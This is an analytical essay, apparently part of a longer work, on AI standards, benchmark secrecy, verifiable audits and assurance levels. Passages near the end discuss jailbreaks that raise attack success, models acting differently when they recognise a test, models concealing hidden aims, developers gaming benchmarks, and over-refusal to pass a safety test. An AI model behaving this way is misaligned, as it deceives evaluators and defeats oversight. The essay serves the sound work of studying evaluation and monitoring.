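The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated July 8, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. Rules for uses such as hiring will apply from December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and rules for AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028.

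It isn't clear that the AI committee was slow for a European standards committee. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) gives the average time to set a standard as six years, which the Commission wants to cut to four. The drafts also had problems that working faster might not have solved. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found faults in their level of detail, scope and the way they fitted together. The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards fall short, but it told the EU's Ombudsman that it had no plans to.

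### Who takes part

One vote per country gives small countries some protection from large ones, but not much from a company that operates in many countries. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described how large technology companies place experts on several national committees, and so influence several votes. One interviewee contrasted people whom Big Tech pays to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who "struggle to put five hours a week in". Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Members from the Global South send smaller delegations and often abstain.

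Wealthy companies don't always take part, though. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. A maker of network equipment has to agree on standards with other makers or its products won't connect to theirs, but OpenAI can sell a chatbot without any such agreement.

Bringing in more people has also slowed the work. Some interviewees said that new members reopened questions the committee had nearly agreed on, and that many could not attend consistently. Critics often complain that federated standards are too slow and too exclusive, but fixing one of these problems can easily make the other worse.

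Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies had too much weight on the EU's committee. The Commission replied that, in a survey of the committee, more than half of the experts were independents, academics, or from civil society or public authorities. But CEN and CENELEC keep the results on a platform that outsiders can't enter, and their list of members doesn't name employers. A headcount also doesn't measure how many hours each person can give, and an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of November 25, found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

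The EU pays for some counterweight to corporate influence. It gives the consumer body ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, for their work on all standards, not only those on AI. Small Business Standards, which receives €1.65 million, leads the working group responsible for the drafts on risk and quality management. The sums are modest, but leading that group gives Small Business Standards real influence, which critics of corporate dominance need to take into account.

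### Selling the text

Formal standards bodies finance much of their work by selling documents. DIN was selling the draft on risk management from €173.40 during the public comment period, though it also runs a portal where registered users can read drafts without buying them.

Selling standards also gives the bodies a reason to keep the drafting private. Experts who contribute to a European standard assign the exploitation rights to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national bodies that sell it. When Corporate Europe Observatory argued that minutes and working documents should be public, the Commission replied that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The EU's highest court has ordered access to some harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but the Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts.

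The Common Criteria don't rely on income from sales, because governments pay for much of the drafting and vendors pay for the evaluations. ISO could in principle do the same, but somebody would have to replace the lost income, and the companies most able to do so already have a great deal of influence.

### Should formal bodies leave the frontier alone?

In June 2025, Roberts and Ziosi published a study based on interviews with 50 people who write standards in the formal bodies, work for rival organisations such as industry consortia, or use standards in government and business. They chose interviewees for variety and used fairness in large language models as their case study, so the study is good evidence of the problems insiders meet but weak evidence of how common each problem is. They had few alternatives to interviews, because there is little public data on who drafts AI standards and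 none on who adopts them.

Fairness is difficult for a committee of countries to standardise because their laws differ. Under the American "four-fifths rule", an employer may be discriminating if it selects people from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. The committee also has less settled research to draw on, because methods for measuring bias in software that sorts applicants don't transfer easily to a model that writes free text.

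Roberts and Ziosi therefore advise formal bodies to keep to "trailing-edge" matters, where good practice is well established, and mostly to processes and management. They would leave "leading-edge" questions, such as how to test the newest models, to faster organisations, including MLCommons, a consortium that writes benchmarks, and the government institutes for AI safety or security. An ISO standard might then require a company to evaluate its model, and a specification from one of these groups would provide the test.

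The European record supports this advice only in part. The first standard covered quality management, a settled subject, but the draft on logging was fifteen months late even though logging is hardly a frontier subject. For general-purpose models, the EU already has something like the proposed division of labour. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them and was pointing developers to a code of practice. However, following the code doesn't give a developer the presumption of conformity.

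Roberts and Ziosi argue against leaving everything to the faster organisations, even though newer groups such as the Internet Engineering Task Force displaced ISO in setting internet standards. Companies had to agree on internet protocols to make their networks work together, they say, but have no such need to agree on safety or fairness. Somebody therefore has to push them, and governments already know and use the formal bodies. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, an advantage a start-up can't offer its customers, however good its tests are.

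Adam Leon Smith similarly argues that the consensus process makes assurance credible and that common standards save companies from dealing with differing national frameworks. Smith chairs a consortium that UKAS brought together and was writing on UKAS's website, so this is the industry's own view, but companies that sell abroad do have good reason to want one assessment instead of several.

They may not get it, because the trade rules let a country depart from an international standard that wouldn't achieve its aims, and the EU has found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act. CEPA expects companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, and warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost of consultants and auditors. So far, slow consensus has produced a certificate that customers in many countries understand but that doesn't satisfy the EU's regulators.

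The proposed division of labour would also raise the question of who owns the standard. If an ISO standard requires a company to test its model and a consortium supplies the test, the consortium decides in practice what the company must do to pass. Forty-five countries would have voted on the requirement, but the consortium could change the test without asking any of them.

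## Should the criteria and the tests be published?

A consortium that writes the test for somebody else's requirement has even more power if outsiders can't see what it tests. How much this matters depends on whether the consortium hides the criteria or only the test items. A learner driver can study every rule of the road without knowing which route the examiner will choose. Similarly, a consortium can publish the criteria for an AI benchmark and keep the test items secret.

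### The case for public criteria

A company can't prepare for a requirement it hasn't seen. If a vendor knows that its agent mustn't pay refunds above a limit without approval, it can build the approval step the buyer wants before anyone tests the agent. If the requirement were secret, the buyer also wouldn't know what the certificate meant.

Publishing the criteria also lets outsiders object to them. MLCommons publishes the hazards covered by AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) concede in *AILuminate* that the benchmark leaves out bias, follows US cultural norms and had no public comment period. A regulator in Kenya can see these limits before deciding whether to rely on the grades.

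Readers also need the criteria, and much other information, to compare scores. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canadian members of an international network of government evaluators, recommends disclosing at least a test's purpose, its method, the exact system tested, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better.

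The main objection to publication is that companies will do only the minimum needed to pass. A developer that reads AILuminate's list of hazards could train its chatbot to refuse every question on those topics, including harmless ones. MLCommons forbids this and can ban offenders permanently, but it relies partly on developers' own declarations to detect it. Another objection is that publication lets rivals study the criteria, which the owner can then no longer treat as a trade secret. Neither objection addresses the needs of buyers, who have to decide how much to rely on a pass.

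### Why owners hide the test items

Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the web. If a test is on the web too, a model may memorise the answers, and its score is then a poor measure of how it handles new questions. Some benchmarks include a "canary string", a unique marker that lets developers find the file and remove it from their training data, but this works only if developers search for it. A developer can also generate thousands of variations on published questions and train on those. The Canadian evaluators therefore think that owners must withhold a large proportion of the items to reduce the risk substantially, though how large is still in dispute.

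Companies can also tune a model to a test without training on its questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites suspicions that developers choose training examples closely resembling those in SWE-Bench, a public programming benchmark. It also quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that Meta had used different models for different benchmarks when it reported results for Llama 4.

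Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the cost of exposure into a simple formula. How well item *j* separates the best models from one another is

*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

where θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or models have got to know the item. The function φ is highest when θ equals *c*, since a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't rank them. If *z* is 0.8, even a question of ideal difficulty keeps only a fifth of its value.

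Esposito and Zhang conclude that a test's owner should keep current questions secret but disclose who writes them, how it checks for contamination and when it retires them. The advice is sensible, but their model can't prove it, because it assumes that exposing questions lowers validity and that open procedures raise it. Their data, from a company that recruits experts for AI work, cover wages rather than validity, though they do suggest that hard questions are expensive to replace.

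Some items would also be dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions about making a biological weapon. But if a test is secret, nobody outside the organization that owns it can spot a wrong answer key or notice that the questions happen to suit one company's model.

### How AILuminate combines the two

AILuminate covers twelve categories of hazard, from violent crime to bad legal advice. For its first version, MLCommons bought 24,000 prompts from three suppliers and divided them at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can work on the practice prompts, and only the official ones count. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four ways to take the test:

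| Test | Prompts | Access to the prompts | Who judges the answers | Publishable result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open to anyone | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Under MLCommons' licence | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Under MLCommons' licence | MLCommons' private models | No |
| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private models | Yes |

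So the "public" practice set is mostly available on request, and only a tenth of it is free for anyone to download. (The website describes the demo prompts as a sample of the official test, which would defeat the purpose. Ghosh and colleagues describe them as a sample of the practice set, which makes more sense.)

The grading rule is public. MLCommons divides the percentage of a chatbot's answers that break its guidelines by the same percentage for a reference system. It derives the reference from the two best-scoring small, openly available models. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", and 3 or more earns "Poor". If the reference system fails on 2% of prompts, a chatbot that fails on 0.8% has a ratio of 0.4 and gets "Very Good". "Excellent" requires a failure rate of no more than 0.1%, or 12 of the 12,000 official prompts. Because the reference improves over time, "Very Good" may represent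 different failure rates in different years.

MLCommons also hides the group of AI models that judges the answers. A developer who had the judge could use it to filter its own chatbot's replies and get a perfect score without the chatbot being perfectly safe. But hiding the judge prevents outsiders from examining it, and Ghosh and colleagues consider its mistakes the largest source of error they have observed. A result's margin of error can span several grades. The online practice test returns this judge's verdicts, so a developer could still work out which answers it accepts by trying many.

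MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports totals of 59,624 prompts and 109 models for the whole AILuminate family, which now includes tests in several languages and tests with images. The family also has a draft test that keeps the same hazard categories but uses "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, several leading models were "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreaks. In an early study for MLCommons, the firm PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the target model and raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A reader who knows only the criteria can't tell whether a grade describes ordinary use, jailbreaks, or prompts adapted to the model.

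Hidden prompts also become less useful as models improve. MLCommons (2026) plans to retire prompts that no longer distinguish between systems and replace them from a reserve. It cites BenchRisk, a framework that scores benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 kinds of failure. The median longevity score among 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but AILuminate's designers had already worked through what appears to be an early version of its questionnaire. Public criteria let the party being assessed prepare in this way, which makes the high score less surprising.

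Test prompts can also leak in a way that rotation doesn't stop. To test a company's private model, an evaluator normally sends the prompts to the company's servers and trusts it not to keep them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical fix that Google DeepMind and several partners tried in August 2026. After both sides approved the code, the encrypted prompts and the model went into an "enclave", a sealed environment on the processor that keeps its contents from the machine's operator. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the evaluator AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased AILuminate prompts, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade its run. Singapore's AI Safety Institute did the same with its own prompts. As OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of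 a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes, the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust Google's hardware security, although they no longer had to trust Google not to keep their prompts.

### Committing to hidden items in advance

An owner that keeps its test secret can change the test after seeing the results. It could run 500 hidden prompts on two models, dislike the ranking and drop 40 prompts that embarrassed a sponsor, and nobody outside would know.

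An owner can make such a change detectable with a hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Before the test, the owner puts the items *m* in a file, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes

*h* = SHA-256(*r*, *m*)

with a date that a third party can confirm. After retiring the items, the owner releases *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result with *h*. Without the random number, somebody who suspected what the items were could hash the guess and see whether it matched. The file should also contain the scoring rule and the pass mark, since an owner could otherwise change those instead.

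Releasing the whole file would make every item public, so none could be used again as a secret test item. To avoid this, the owner can hash each item separately, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single hash remains, and publish that hash. With 12,000 items, the owner can later prove that any one of them was in the set by releasing the item, its random number and 14 other hashes. An auditor could then ask for 100 items at random. If 5% of the set broke the published criteria, the chance that the sample would include none of those items would be about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

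A match proves only that the owner had fixed those exact items by that date, not that the owner used them, scored the answers honestly or wrote fair questions. A dishonest owner could also publish ten hashes and later reveal only the test behind the most flattering one, so each hash needs a label that ties it to a particular test. If the owner never releases the items, nobody can check the hash. A hash also can't show who else has read the questions, which was the problem with FrontierMath.

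### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of new and very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. Epoch kept the problems private so that models couldn't train on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models.

On that same day, Epoch first disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, as *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath* reports. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch replied there that its contract had barred it from disclosing the arrangement until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on them, and one reader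 advised getting that agreement in writing.

Epoch AI's later statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions. OpenAI could see the statements and solutions except for a holdout set of 50, which wasn't ready when OpenAI announced its score. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

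In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Epoch used a different selection of problems and OpenAI had probably given its earlier version more computing power. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, and nobody has shown that it trained on the problems.

The test's problems were still hard and the answers still had to be right, so Branford and Kraft go too far in thinking that the deal invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation. But a promise not to train on a test doesn't stop its owner from using it in other ways. OpenAI could have seen which kinds of problem appeared, compared several versions of a model on them, and announced a result only when it liked one. There is no evidence that it did, but other developers didn't have the option.

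Epoch promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying and who would see their work. It also began publishing its own test results. By August 2026, Our World in Data described a benchmark of 300 problems plus 50 exceptionally difficult ones, only 12 of them public. It told readers that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models were among those tested. These steps improve disclosure but don't by themselves remove OpenAI's access to the original questions. The holdout set helps, but 50 problems is a small sample. A model that solves 12 of them scores 24%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 37%. A test this imprecise would expose wholesale memorisation but could easily miss a modest advantage.

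### Do public criteria make measures agree?

Investors have long had competing ESG ratings, which score how companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon studied six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. By comparison, credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's had a correlation of 0.92.

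To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and divided the disagreement into three sources. Scope, or what an agency chose to include, accounted for 38%. One agency might count lobbying, for example, while another ignored it. Weights, or how much each category counted, accounted for only 6%. The remaining 56% came from measurement. Two agencies might both rate labour practices, but one would look at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits. The researchers also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to score it well across categories.

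The study didn't compare agencies before and after they published their criteria, so it is indirect evidence about publication. But it suggests that an AI scheme that publishes only its headings and weights will leave out the main cause of disagreement. Readers need the exact indicator, the data behind it and the rule for calculating the indicator from the data. These details would show them why two scores differ, but the scores will keep differing until the raters adopt the same measure.

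Two scorecards of AI companies show how much publication can vary. The Future of Life Institute released the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index in December 2025. The same month, Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University and grades companies on how much they disclose about their models.

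| | AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 8 | 13 |
| Criteria | 35 indicators in six domains | 100 indicators, each worth one point |
| Evidence | Public material and a voluntary company survey | Public material and reports from companies that cooperate |
| Who decides | Eight outside experts, who grade each domain | The research team, indicator by indicator |
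| Best result | Anthropic, C+ | IBM, 95 out of 100 |
| Worst result | Alibaba Cloud, D− | xAI and Midjourney, 14 out of 100 |
| Can an outsider recompute it? | Only roughly, by averaging the domain grades | Yes, by adding up the published points |

Anyone who disputes a transparency score can find the indicator, read the reason for the decision and recalculate the total with that point changed. Safety Index grades are harder to check this way because, although the indicators and evidence are public, no formula converts them into a grade. Eight other experts given the same evidence might well arrive at a different one.

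The transparency index is easier to recompute partly because it measures something simpler. A company earns a point for disclosing information, even if the information is alarming. The Safety Index panel had to judge, among other things, whether companies had credible plans for controlling AI more capable than people, and gave none of them better than a D. I would still want a panel to make that judgement, and no checklist of disclosures could replace it.

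Seven companies appear in both scorecards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rank above the other four in each, but xAI ranks fourth on safety and last on transparency. The scorecards measure different things, so the difference in xAI's rank doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

Publishing the criteria also helps readers compare scores after the owner changes them. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the researchers had also made the indicators more demanding and graded a different group of companies. Since both sets of indicators are public, a sceptic can score one edition by the other's rules and see how much of the fall remains.

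Benchmarks can use the same name for different measures. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and records how each calculates its results. One "safety score" measures whether a model leaks forbidden information, and another is a weighted measure of medical safety. A high refusal rate is good on a test of harmful requests but bad on a test of harmless ones. The paper gives examples of such clashes but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how common they are. The definitions were public, but a reader who compares only the headline numbers will miss the difference.

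### Few authors, little upkeep

If owners publish both the criteria and the test items, anyone can write a rival test, but in practice a few institutions seem to have most of the influence. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) started with a registry of 248 benchmarks and kept the 134 with a public paper, code and data. They gave each benchmark an influence score of log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars), where stars are users' bookmarks on GitHub. They divided each score equally among the institutions behind the benchmark.

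They report that the top institution held about 31% of all influence and the top three nearly half, while the most prolific model developer made only 17% of the models in their data. Google had more connections than any other institution in their network of institutions, benchmarks and authors, so a company that sells AI models is also a leading source of the tests for them.

The direction of this finding is plausible, but its numbers are inconsistent. The paper gives 0.89 for the Gini coefficient of influence, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means one institution has everything, but the baseline in its robustness check is 0.675. It also reports a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares, of 0.042 in one place and 0.020 in another. An institution with a 31% share would alone contribute 0.096, more than either total. Cebrian and colleagues also used a language model to infer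 many authors' employers, and their requirement for public data excluded tests with hidden items.

They then built a simulation to see what might reduce concentration. At each of 10,000 steps, an evaluator either created a new benchmark or chose an existing one, preferring popular benchmarks and avoiding overused ones. With no new benchmarks, one came to dominate. A stronger dislike of overused benchmarks made little difference, but introducing new ones ended the dominance, even when the chance of creating one was as low as 1 in 10,000 per step. That rate produces about one new benchmark in the whole run, so the result needs checking before anyone bases a policy on it.

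Benchmarks need maintenance to stay useful, and a test that anyone can download needs new items more than most. But researchers get more credit for publishing a new benchmark than for repairing an old one. Solanke classed the GitHub repositories of 137 of the 195 safety benchmarks (70%) as stale, along with 96 datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face. Some of these repositories may be quiet because their authors have finished, and an old dataset can still be useful for reproducing old results. MLCommons pays staff and contractors to maintain AILuminate, partly with money from sponsors. Companies that sponsored the first release could choose to have their own systems included in the results.

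## Can an outsider check the evidence behind a certificate?

A buyer can learn from published criteria what a certified AI agent should do. To check whether the agent does it, the buyer would need evidence such as test logs and the auditor's working papers, which certifiers and their clients usually keep private. Evidence ranges from the company's word to a test that strangers can verify. An outsider has to trust the company less at each higher step of the ladder below, but always has to trust somebody.

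| Evidence | Whom an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|
| 1. The company's own statement | The company |
| 2. Documents that the company shows to an assessor | The company, to show complete and accurate documents, and the assessor, to read them critically |
| 3. Tests that the assessor runs | The assessor, to test and report fairly, and the company, to hand over the same system that it sells |
| 4. Raw results that a second assessor can examine | The company, as before, and the two assessors, not to share a blind spot |
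| 5. A run that anyone can verify | The maker of the secure hardware, or the mathematics behind a proof, and whoever wrote the test |

Anthropic's reports on its own research show how much an outsider can learn from a private version that the public one leaves out. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read a private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Someone with only the public version couldn't have known the estimate was that close. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed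 an early warning threshold.

An assessor can also track what a company does with its documents after a review. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, expected Anthropic to update the public version, and promised a further review if the update materially affected its opinions. But it is hard to tell from documents alone what a company has left out.

The third rung requires the assessor to have access to the system itself. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR two versions of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) reported that its measurement of the model's performance on software tasks depended heavily on how it chose to analyse the results. A second assessor with the same logs might have made other choices and got a different number. METR also reported that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

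In accredited certification, an accreditation body checks some of the certifier's evidence. UKAS, for example, examines some of a certifier's past audit files, though not the file behind every certificate. No accreditation body has the authority to examine the files of AIUC, which runs AIUC-1's tests itself.

### A test run that anyone can verify

On the top rung, an outsider can check that a particular test produced a particular score on a particular model, without seeing the test or the model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge. It uses an enclave, the same kind of sealed environment as in Google DeepMind's double-blind trial, and adds a public, signed record of the result. The procedure has six steps:

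1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, meaning both the questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. An enclave starts from software that anyone can inspect and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which software is running and which key belongs to it.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature. The developer then encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts the test. Neither can read the other's files.
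4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test on the model and produces a single overall score.
5. The chip signs a record of the score together with the hashes of the model and the test, which identify the files without revealing them. The enclave publishes this record in an open log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave calculates the hash of the model that the developer has loaded, and stops if it doesn't match the log. Each reply comes with a signature that ties it to the tested model and its score.

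With an ordinary certificate, a company can submit one version of a model and sell another. The last step addresses this weakness because the customer's enclave would not run the substitute.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the system on Amazon's cloud with a small Llama model, compressed to fit in the enclave's memory, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave. The same model, uncompressed, cost $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, so the enclave run was about 48 times as expensive, and it was also about 110 times slower. The paper's introduction gives the cost as only 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that ratio matches a conventional processor without an enclave, which cost $2.61. Adding the enclave more than doubled that price. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in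 enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, though they didn't test one.

The system still depends on the chip's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. The parties can repeat the audit on other makers' hardware and let outsiders decide which signature to believe, but this makes a leak more likely, because an attacker who breaks into any one of the enclaves can steal the model and the test.

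A developer whose model is too large for the audit can submit a compressed copy. The enclave will certify that the copy came from the original, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model.

A newer method doesn't need a trusted chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove cryptographically that this model produced each response. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. That is far too much for everyday use, but an assessor could use it on a sample of test prompts to check that the provider hadn't substituted a safer model.

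With either method, the signature is just as valid for a bad test as for a good one. Even an excellent test supports a weaker conclusion than many buyers would assume.

### What 5,000 clean tests show

Suppose an assessor gives a refund agent 5,000 independent tests and it fails none of them. If the agent fails each test with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound for *n* clean tests is approximately

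*p* = 3/*n* = 3/5,000 = 0.06%

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a retailer then used the agent for a million similar requests, it could see as many as 600 failures, and that would still be consistent with the test result. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the assessor would need about three million clean tests.

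The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but many attack scenarios, including AIUC-1's, are variants of one another. An agent that resists one variant will probably resist its close relatives too. If the 5,000 scenarios amounted to only 50 separate attacks, the bound would be about 6%, a hundred times as high.

The bound also doesn't apply to uses that differ from the tests. An assessor may write all the prompts in English, while a third of the retailer's customers write in Spanish. Fraudsters are a harder case because they try things until something works and then repeat it, so most of their requests could exploit a weakness that would show up only once in 10,000 ordinary ones.

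Updating the model also ends the guarantee, because the 5,000 results came from testing the old one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds. On that timescale, even a quarterly retest may come too late.

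The model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that awareness of being evaluated affects models' behaviour. If that is true of the refund agent, the 0.06% measures only its behaviour in tests, and the rate in real use is unknown.

### Can tests prove that a danger is absent?

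Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, build a general argument on this last problem. A model with no hidden aim and a model that conceals one during every test would produce the same record, so an assessor could not tell them apart with any number of tests. Yet laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, shows no early signs of escaping control and lacks catastrophic capabilities.

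Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 governance instruments, including the EU AI Act and California's SB-53, and compared the access each one relies on with the access independent evaluators usually get. They found that, for the most serious risks, the instruments rely on access to the model's internals, while evaluators can mostly only observe its outputs. They acknowledge that their coding of the instruments requires judgement about what each text implies.

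They propose supplementing tests with evidence from the model's internal workings. One tool is the linear probe, a simple statistical detector that researchers train on a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

They restrict the argument to the most dangerous hidden properties and accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias or the presence of a capability. The claim that an agent obeys a $100 limit on refunds is similarly narrow, so the objection doesn't apply to much of what AI certificates cover today.

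The best reply to the argument about hidden aims is that it holds only if the model recognises practically every test. If the model recognises nine in ten, it fails to recognise about 500 of the 5,000. If it misbehaves in none of those 500, the rule of three puts its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test below 0.6%. This falls well short of proof, because nobody knows the real recognition rate and the tests that a model recognises most easily may be the ones that matter most. But the tests still provide some evidence, and an assessor can strengthen it by making them harder to recognise.

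Probes don't provide proof either. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses include 100 deceptive ones. A probe with the accuracy above would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive. Seth and Sankarapu agree that these methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

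An assessor can also look for evidence from settings that give the model fewer signs that it is being tested, such as its training and employees' everyday use. The company has to give the assessor access to records from those settings.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading developers. Depending on the audit's level and scope, auditors might need access to the model's internals, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff.

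| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A broader view of risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
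| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, with access across the company's systems and processes | More than at AAL-2, but without excluding deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough access and checking to expose deception | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Two of the paper's 48 authors work for AIUC, and others work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would get more work if auditing became normal. The scale is still useful, because "audited" alone could refer to any of its levels.

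An audit's AAL measures only how much the auditor has to trust the company, not how much outsiders have to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, but give the public only a summary or a redacted version, so even an AAL-4 audit could leave outsiders with no evidence to check.

### What the assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI may publish

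In the autumn of 2026, both companies began to let assessors work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR on October 15. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

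A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with separate tasks: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their terms in some detail. Transluce's are in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

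| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A few models, at least one of them internal, and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, for four months |
| What the company can have removed | Certain sensitive findings | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
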